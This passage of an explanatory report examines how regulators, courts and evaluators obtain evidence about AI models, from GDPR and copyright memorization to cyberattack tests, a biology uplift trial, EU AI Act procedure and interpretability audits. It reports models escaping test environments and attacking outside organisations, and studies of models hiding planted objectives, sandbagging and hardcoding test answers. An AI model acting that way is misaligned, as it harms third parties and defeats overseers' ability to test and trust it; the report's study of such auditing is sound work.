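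The failed attempts to reproduce the story don't refute noyb, because the story may have been a rare output. ChatGPT later stopped producing it, but noyb attributes this to web search, so it doesn't show that the weights changed. An authority could learn much more by ordering OpenAI to run Holmen's question several thousand times on the original version with search switched off, both with and without the earlier conversation.

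### Changing the definition

The answer could also change without any new experiment if the law redefined personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, one amendment would have established that data are not necessarily personal even if they could be used to identify someone. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected, and the Supervisor said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

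On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They also supported new rules on the use of sensitive data to train AI models, which noyb's *AI* (2026) criticises as a source of "massive loopholes". The European Parliament still had to settle its own position before negotiations on the final text could begin. The Board's threshold therefore stands for now, but a later compromise could change the definition so that a model that legally contains personal data no longer does, even if its weights stay the same.

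### The Copyright Office reads the comments

The US Copyright Office advises Congress and the courts on copyright. In August 2023 it published questions about AI and received more than 10,000 comments. Its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025) uses these comments and other public information, and takes no position on specific cases.

The commenters disagreed about memorization much as the parties do in court. Google said that a model contains no copy of its training data, and OpenAI described weights as "large strings of numbers". Publishers pointed to near-identical outputs. Meta cited a study that found a memorization rate of about 1% in one language model. The Office checked the study and noted that even 1% might not be trivial, because the model's training set had more than 200 million documents.

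To reconcile the two sides, the Office used Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument that the patterns a model learns range from very abstract to so specific that they are the training data. The Office reasoned that if a model produces a near-copy of a work that was not in the prompt, the weights must contain the work in some form. Under American law, a copy must be fixed, and someone must be able to perceive or reproduce the work from it, even if only with a machine's help. Weights stay the same unless someone trains the model further, and software can display the works memorized in them. The Office therefore saw a "strong argument" that copying such weights also copies the memorized works, even if the copier had no part in the training.

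Two court rulings on whether a model can itself infringe copyright seemed to conflict because they addressed different allegations. In 2023 the judge in *Kadrey* called the idea that Llama itself was an infringing derivative work "nonsensical", but the plaintiffs had not alleged that Llama output their books. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the artists alleged that the model still contained their works, and the judge let the claim proceed. The Office agreed that the answer depends on whether the model has memorized substantial protected expression from the work in dispute.

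American copyright law and European privacy law may differ in how they treat the difficulty of extracting material from a model. Under the European Data Protection Board's test, a model doesn't count as personal data just because it contains a phone number that nobody could realistically extract. The U.S. Copyright Office treats ease of access as potentially relevant to fair use, which is a separate question from whether the weights are a copy.

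The Office released its report on 9 May 2025 as a "pre-publication version" and promised a final one soon. The final version had still not appeared by July, according to HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025), which also notes that the Trump administration had fired the head of the Library of Congress, which the Office is part of. A court may find the report's reasoning persuasive but doesn't have to follow it.

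### Rules first, tests later

None of the four agencies tested a model for these documents, for several reasons. The Board said the Irish request raised "systemic, abstract and novel issues" affecting many companies, and it leaves investigations of particular models to national authorities. The GDPR also requires companies to demonstrate their own compliance. The Copyright Office's job was to advise Congress while dozens of lawsuits were pending. Both the Board and the Copyright Office also said the technology was changing fast, so a result for one model might soon have been out of date.

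This approach sets a threshold quickly. The Board took about three months to answer a question that would have taken years to reach the Court of Justice, and it can revise the answer later. But under the French guidance, the developer is the first to apply the threshold to an actual model, and a developer that wants to stay outside the GDPR has an incentive to choose weak attacks and stop testing early. Publishing the full test log would help, though CNIL only recommends sharing the analysis.

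The GDPR lets national authorities demand information, carry out audits and obtain access to a company's premises and equipment, so an authority could run its own attacks on the weights as well as read the file. It could also measure how much the developer's tests miss. Before training, an independent tester could add records of 1,000 invented people to the data, each with a made-up address and some repeated more often than others. If the developer's attacks later recovered only 300 of the addresses and a stronger method could extract many more, the attacks' failure to find any real addresses would be poor evidence of anonymity. Because the records must be added before training, the authority would need to arrange this with the developer long before anyone complained.

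## How public bodies decide what a model can do

A data protection authority can set a threshold and leave the testing to developers, but a public body that wants to know whether a model can break into a company's network, or help a beginner make a virus, needs test results. These results depend heavily on how the tester ran the model, so two competent testers can report very different abilities for the same weights. This can happen even when the result looks easier to judge than a list of token probabilities, such as whether the model got into the network.

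### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from ARC Prize, an American foundation that tests AI models. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. ARC Prize lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, the stronger version, got this score on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

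The harness is the software that passes moves between the game and the model and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected in July that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move from a list of past moves and some brief notes. OpenAI switched on two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarizes old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

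ARC Prize replied that it avoids settings specific to one provider so that comparisons are fair, The Decoder reports. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, however, the foundation ran it both ways and published the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
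| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning mattered a lot on the standard setup, where a little reasoning was worse than none, but it hardly mattered on the adapted setup. The adapted runs were also cheaper. The best score cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 on the standard setup.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised a score of 99.9%, while The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stressed 62.7%. Both scores are correct, but they come from different setups, and the choice of setup can reverse a ranking. Mowshowitz gives a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup, which puts it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's results page lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2, presumably on an adapted setup, which puts it behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

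ARC Prize now reports both scores because the standard setup shows how models compare under identical, minimal conditions, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. A safety regulator should usually care more about the higher score, since an attacker can use the best settings available.

Test results also depend on how many tokens and attempts the tester allows. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated 32-step attack against a small, weakly defended network. It reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The institute plotted each model's progress against the number of tokens it had used, up to 100 million. A tester who allowed fewer tokens, or only two or three attempts, could easily have reported that the model could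 not finish. An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, if the attempts are independent.

### A government test of an attack on a network

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the UK's science department. On 1 December 2026 it published results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the simulated network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute had planted a weakness in earlier networks for models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network had stronger security and no planted weakness.

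The institute spent five months building the network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The results were:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
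| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The "five hours" in the headlines was the time GPT-6.2 Astra took on its fastest run, which cost about $50. A typical run took three times as long.

Twelve successes in a row show that the model can do this reliably under the test conditions. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, so the true rate is probably higher. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are weaker evidence. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes the institute's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

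The test conditions limit how far the successes apply to real companies. The institute ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in mid-November, without its safeguards against hacking. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test didn't measure whether the models could avoid detection. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but less to search. The models had no internet access.

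The institute also disclosed that a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no login details, but the institute says they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. The next version of its test will cover two starting points separately, one outside the network and one inside.

OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cybersecurity risk rating, "Critical". OpenAI applies that rating to a model that meets either of two criteria. The first is that the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. The institute said its results supported the rating for both Astra models, relying particularly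 on the second criterion.

That support is substantial because the institute designed its own test instead of only reviewing OpenAI's scores. But the configuration error casts doubt on the phrase "from start to finish", because the models may have skipped part of the break-in. The results are strong evidence that the models can move through a hardened network on their own once they have a foothold, but weaker evidence that they can gain one.

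Zero Energy was a single simulated network, so it could not show that the models meet the first criterion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a private company that tests AI models, has some evidence on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of Irregular's easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. The labels are only a rough guide to difficulty, since the model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. These results don't contradict the institute, because OpenAI's definition requires only one of the two criteria, and a model that failed the elite challenges may still pass them with better elicitation.

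Readers also have less reason than usual to suspect that the developer chose a convenient answer. A "Critical" rating may be good publicity, but it also obliges OpenAI to add safeguards, and a developer that wanted to avoid them would have had a motive to rate the model too low. Thesis9 reports that the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on hacking help and restricted a more permissive version to approved security users.

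### A trial with 153 beginners

Regulators also want to know whether a model makes unskilled people more dangerous. Testing the model alone can't settle that, because the answer depends on the difference between what people achieve with the model and without it. Medical researchers face the same problem with drugs and use randomized trials, in which they assign the treatment at random.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial in a Massachusetts laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous questions, were off. Over eight weeks, the participants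 attempted tasks representing the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease.

The researchers took several precautions that would help in a dispute. Before the participants started, they registered completion of three central tasks as the main outcome. An independent statistician ran the random assignment. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from, and the researchers wrote their analysis code before they found out. After the sessions ended, they lowered the passing mark for one task because the original had been unrealistic. They didn't yet know which group this would help, which makes the late change less suspicious.

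Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is well within chance, but too few people succeeded in either group to estimate the size of any effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

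The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the tasks were much harder than expected. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

Some other results suggest a modest benefit. Among people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, the easiest of the three tasks, against 55.3% of those without, a gap just short of statistical significance. The gap was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. A statistical model that pooled the tasks put the typical benefit at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

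The trial may also understate how much the models could help someone more skilled at using them. The participants with models had four hours of training in using them, and 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and nobody had to obtain materials, so the trial can't show whether a beginner could manage the whole project.

The null result therefore applies only to beginners using mid-2025 models over eight weeks, and even for them it doesn't rule out a doubling. It provides almost no evidence about experts, or about the much stronger models available by the end of 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. A developer that cited the trial as proof that its newest model is safe would be misusing it.

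Trials are also slow. The last session took place in August 2025, and the paper is dated February 2026. By contrast, the UK institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra and published the results within a month. A regulator could use a quick test to decide whether to allow a release, and a trial to find out later whether the test predicted anything about real users. When success is rare, a trial should also measure partial progress. Hong and colleagues found that the group with models got further through most of the individual steps, a difference that did not appear in the count of finishers.

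### The European procedure

The UK institute can publish a finding but can't fine anyone over it. In the EU, the AI Act (2024) gives the European Commission power to decide whether a general-purpose model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it. The Commission's AI Office does the work. The steps are these:

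1. **Presumption.** The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.
2. **Notice.** The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will.
3. **Rebuttal.** The developer can argue in its notice that this particular model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the extra duties apply.
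4. **Designation.** The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. After six months, the developer can ask it to reconsider.
5. **Alert.** The panel can send the Commission a reasoned alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.
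6. **Documents.** The Commission can demand information from the developer, including the results of its tests.
7. **Evaluation.** The AI Office can test the model itself if the documents don't show whether the developer has complied, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, and demand access through the model's programming interface or by other means, including the source code.
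8. **Orders and fines.** The Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

The threshold is easy to apply because it doesn't require testing the model. For most language models, the number of training operations is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 70B, with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations by this formula, a little below the threshold. The largest model in the same family, with 405 billion parameters, used nearly four times the threshold.

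The number of training operations is only a rough guide to a model's capability. GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with no additional training. This is a good reason to have designation as a second route, and to let the panel issue alerts about smaller models.

The rebuttal step gives a developer a reason to test its model badly, since a low score helps show that the model is less capable. OpenAI had no such motive when it complained about the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, but another company could submit only a low score from a similar setup. The Commission should ask for results from the setup in which the model performs best, along with the number of attempts and the budget. The Act leaves much of the testing detail to a code of practice and, eventually, to harmonised standards.

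The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The first case on which it is known to have acted came from company disclosures rather than a training threshold or a capability score. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

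Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that, by early December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission has reached the sixth step but has not announced any use of its power to evaluate a model.

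Both developers have said that their models broke into other companies' systems, so the models' ability to do this is hardly in dispute. The argument is about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers doubt it applies here. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A test by the AI Office could show whether the companies' safeguards now work, but it would not settle the legal question.

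### An accuracy claim and an accusation

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles claims about capability more simply, by asking the company for its evidence. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In *FTC Order Requires Workado to Back Up Artificial Intelligence Detection Claims* (2025), the agency alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, barely better than chance. It also alleged that the model behind the tool worked effectively only on academic writing, although Workado had said that its developers used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

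American law requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The FTC therefore had to show only that Workado lacked adequate evidence for its 98% claim, not how accurate the tool really was. Workado settled, so no judge heard experts on the 53% figure, which remains an allegation. The order became final in August 2025. It requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well such tools work, to keep that evidence, and to notify customers.

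This puts the burden on the party that has the model and chose to make the claim, and it spares the regulator a long argument about testing. It works well against exaggeration but offers little protection against a developer that keeps quiet about a dangerous capability, because that developer has made no claim to substantiate. The regulator also has to check what kind of test supports a figure, because a tool could be 98% accurate on academic abstracts and 53% accurate on blog posts, just as Astra has two correct scores on the same games.

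A much larger dispute concerns distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The accusation involves several factual questions that each need different evidence.

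American developers can use their own records to show that someone collected a large number of outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed the accounts to them using evidence such as IP addresses and the technical details of the requests. Outsiders can't check these claims without seeing the records.

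An investigator would need a company's training data or some distinctive trace in its model to prove that the company then trained on those outputs. Output from a Chinese model that resembles Claude's, or even identifies the model as Claude, is weak evidence because the public web contains a lot of text from American chatbots.

It is harder still to show how much the practice helped. Sixteen million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each would come to 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1. They could still matter, because developers often use small amounts of high-quality text late in training to teach particular skills. The best test would be to train the accused company's model twice, with and without the outputs, and compare the results. Only that company could easily do this.

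Reuters (2026) reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. An unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. These positions differ mostly on how much distillation helped, which can't be determined from the account records.

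The security agencies' accusation has also not been tested at a hearing. The agencies may have good intelligence that they can't publish, but the companies can't challenge evidence they haven't seen. It is hard to think of a body that could order Anthropic to hand over its logs and also order DeepSeek to hand over its training data. Until one exists, governments will probably act on this claim without anyone having tested it.

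### When the developer and the evaluator disagree

In the ARC-AGI-3 dispute, OpenAI thought the standard test understated what its models could do, while ARC Prize, the evaluator, thought special settings would make comparisons unfair. ARC Prize decided what went on its own leaderboard, and it sensibly settled the dispute by running both setups and labelling the results. But ARC Prize is a private foundation, and no model release or fine depended on the score.

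There appears to be no public case yet of a government body overruling a developer's own assessment of a dangerous capability. In the one prominent evaluation, the UK institute and OpenAI agreed. If they had disagreed, the institute could have published its view, but OpenAI would still have decided whether to release the model, unless another authority had the power to intervene.

In the EU, the Commission would decide. This arrangement is clearer, though the Commission would be both investigator and judge until the case reached a court. The AI Act also lets it appoint members of the scientific panel to evaluate a model that the panel has raised an alert about. Those members could find it awkward to report that their alert was mistaken, so the Commission would do better to choose evaluators who had no part in raising it.

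A disagreement should be easier to resolve if the evaluator has got the model to perform the task. The developer can examine the logs and argue that the evaluator gave the model too much help, but it can't plausibly say that the model failed. If the evaluator has only failures, the developer's private tests may show that the model can do more, and the evaluator should see them before reaching a conclusion. The hardest case is when both have failed but disagree about how hard they tried. No number of failed runs can settle that by itself, so someone has to decide in advance how much effort is enough.

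Many narrower disagreements would be cheap to settle. For example, if OpenAI had denied that GPT-6.2 Astra was "Critical" and argued that the configuration error had let it into Zero Energy, the institute could have corrected the error and run the test twelve more times. At the median cost per run, this would have cost about $2,000 in model usage.

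## Evidence about a model's internal representations

Testing what a model can do won't settle a dispute about how it reaches its answers. Suppose a company deletes names and pronouns from job applications, then uses a language model to score them. A rejected applicant suspects that the model still infers which applicants are women and gives them lower scores. The company replies that the model has no information about anyone's sex.

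The applicant claims that the model has an internal representation of a protected trait. For this to be true, a pattern in the model's activations or weights must carry information about applicants' sex, and that pattern must affect the score. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the other. The same problem arises with a claim that a model represents a fact. A pattern may differ between texts that place the Eiffel Tower in Paris and texts that place it in Rome without influencing how the model answers a question about the tower. Showing that a model has a goal takes more evidence, because a goal should affect what the model does in many situations, including ones the expert hadn't thought of when looking for the pattern.

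### Reading information with a probe

A probe is a simple formula that predicts some property of the input from the model's activations. To build one for the hiring model, an expert would collect applications from people whose sex is known, run them through the model and record the activations a₁ to aₙ at one point in the computation. The expert would then look for multipliers w₁ to wₙ and a constant b such that

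w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

is positive for women and negative for men. The result counts only if it holds for new applications. With 5,000 activations per application and only 2,000 applications, some set of multipliers will almost always fit the data perfectly, even if the expert assigned the labels "woman" and "man" by tossing a coin.

If the probe correctly identifies the applicant's sex in 90% of new applications, the activations carry information about sex, but the model need not have learned anything about it. If an application mentions a women's rowing team, almost anything computed from that text will keep some trace of the words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes how probes and more elaborate methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers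 showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. An expert should therefore also run the probe on an untrained copy of the hiring model. If it scores 88% there, the 90% is little evidence that the trained model learned anything about sex.

Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Imagine a tiny model with two activations: e, the applicant's years of experience, and s, which is 1 for women and 0 for men. Its last step is

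score = 50 + 5e + 0s.

A probe could read s correctly for every applicant, but changing s would never change a score. Women might still score lower on average, for instance because career breaks had given them fewer years of experience. That may be unlawful too, but anyone can check it from the scores.

### Splitting activations into features

A probe can find only what the expert decided to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of recurring patterns, called features:

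a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, and each f is that pattern's strength in the current input. There are many patterns, but nearly all have zero strength for any one input. To name a pattern, or feature, an expert reads the texts in which it is strongest. If one feature of the hiring model was strongest on "women's rowing team", "girls' school" and "maternity leave", the expert might call it "woman".

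This method can turn up traits that nobody suspected. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, had an AI agent investigate a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation and to hide this. With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. When it could also see the model's features, some of which concerned AI governance, it succeeded in 8. (Two tools that needed no access to the activations did better still, with 15.)

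However, naming a feature and working out what it means for the model's behaviour both require judgment. Another of the models cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. Its features pointed to the format of such problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The sum of the features also only approximates the activations, so an expert who finds no feature for sex can't conclude that the activations carry no information about it.

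### Changing an activation

To learn whether the model uses a pattern, an expert has to change the pattern and see what happens to the output. If v is the pattern associated with being a woman, scaled to length one, then

a′ = a − (a·v)v

removes it from the activations and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The expert then lets the model finish computing the score. Suppose women's scores rise by four points on average, men's hardly move, and removing randomly chosen patterns has no such effect. That would be strong evidence that the model uses the pattern to mark women down.

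An expert can also add a pattern to a model's activations, which researchers call steering. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on a model that had acquired a preference for cats through extra training on lists of numbers. The researchers measured the average difference between its activations and the original model's on unrelated web text, then added that difference to its activations while it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The answer began by offering a "cozy cat coffee".

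Steering can also create behaviour the model would not otherwise show. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. An opposing expert should therefore ask whether the change was larger than any that happens in normal use. Finding no effect can also mislead, because the model may hold the same information in several places. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

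The applicant may not need internal evidence. She could replace "women's rowing team" with "men's rowing team" in a thousand applications and compare the scores. This is also an intervention, and a judge could follow it without knowing what an activation is. Internal evidence is more useful when the clue can't be replaced on its own, perhaps because it is spread through the style of the whole application, or when the model may behave differently during testing.

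Access to a model's weights can also add little to what queries reveal. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, asked GPT-6 Astra to describe models that predict how stroke patients will fare. For two neural networks, its descriptions reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the predictions when it had the weights and 94.7% when it could only query them. But those networks were tiny, and the gap could be wider for a large language model.

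### The argument over neurons

Experts also disagree about which patterns are the model's natural units. In this debate, a neuron is a single activation in one type of layer. The model multiplies it by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to what later layers receive. One neuron can respond to unrelated concepts. For example, early researchers found a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many similar cases seemed to follow. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so unrelated concepts share the same neurons. Researchers used sparse autoencoders to try to separate these concepts.

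Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped find some of the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread that evidence. The essay estimates that in one open language model, counting positive and negative activations separately, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. It argues that many neurons that appear to mix several jobs have one job that has spread to neighbouring ideas. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and accepts that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing".

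Others have found supporting evidence. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues had reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Cammarata co-wrote that paper, so it is not independent confirmation, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues concede that some neurons are mixed. Shone and Dunlap, both of Anthropic, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

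inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply, applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs for each token falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models get bigger. But the number it needs rises about twentyfold, so there is much more to explain in a large model.

These measurements address more than one question. A neuron that responded to cats in one picture and cars in another would have two unrelated jobs, but it might never add both concepts at once. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in a small Llama model that adds the name "John" whether the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the authorship of one of the Gospels. An expert who counts jobs by what the neuron adds would find one, while an expert who counts by what activates it would find two. Rival experts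 should have to specify in their joint statement which they mean.

An adjudicator often doesn't need to decide whether a pattern inside a model is a neuron, a feature or something else. If removing the pattern reliably raises women's scores, the distinction hardly matters. It matters more if the company claims that its model has no representation of sex, because an expert who searched the neurons one by one could miss information carried only by a combination of them.

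### What adjudicators have used instead

The judges in the GEMA, Getty and *Kadrey* cases did not base their findings on probes, features or interventions. In GEMA, the Munich court held that it was enough for the model to contain the lyrics in a reproducible form, so nobody had to locate "Atemlos" among the parameters. The European Data Protection Board's test likewise concerns what someone could obtain from a model.

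Outputs are good evidence of copying or disclosure, but they are less reliable for checking a developer's claim that it has removed something from a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A regulator that ordered a deletion and then checked only the outputs could therefore approve a model that still held the information. But before relying on an expert's reading of the model's activations instead, the regulator would need to know how often such readings are wrong.

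### Searching for something planted

The best way to find out whether a method can detect a trait in a model is a blind trial. One group trains a trait into a model, and another group looks for it without knowing what it is.

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known trial in 2025. They used a model with 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. *Diff Mining* (2026) gives the example of a belief that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. The model's hidden objective was to exploit these supposed preferences, and further training taught it to conceal them. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams searching for the objective found it. Such searches can succeed, but the trial included no harmless models, so it couldn't show how often teams would report an objective that wasn't there.

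*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could identify models that sandbag, which means performing below their real ability in a test. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and two other organisations prepared two models that sandbagged and three that didn't, some of which had harmless quirks. A team of three or four investigators had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try prompts and run probes. They wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbagging and caught only one of the two sandbaggers, so they were right about one of the five models. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models further, they were right about two, while tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

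The probes pointed to one of the sandbaggers, but they also raised false alarms, and the team had trouble deciding when to trust them. The researchers acknowledge that one team and a handful of models can't establish an error rate. A method that wrongly flagged 37% of harmless models would flag three out of three such models about 5% of the time. The trial does show that competent people with plenty of access can be badly wrong. Courts could borrow its rule that, to win, the investigators had to support each accusation with evidence a referee could follow.

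Human trials are slow, and a team can't repeat one once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore tested an AI agent on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The figure rose to 58.0% when a tool also gave the model many varied openings to continue, but fell to 22.3% when the agent could instead steer the model towards honesty. Tools that used the models' activations helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best tools that used only inputs and outputs. These figures overstate the agent's accuracy, because it could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the figures also don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

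False alarms can be very common. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an AI auditor on a model with no planted quirk. The auditor correctly reported no quirk in only 49% of trials under one version of the instructions to the model and 53% under another. Its wrong answers were mostly vague, harmless-sounding goals that could fit almost any model. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective, and a method flags 90% of these but also half of the clean models. Out of 100 models, it will flag 9 that have a hidden objective and 45 that don't, so five in six flagged models will be clean.

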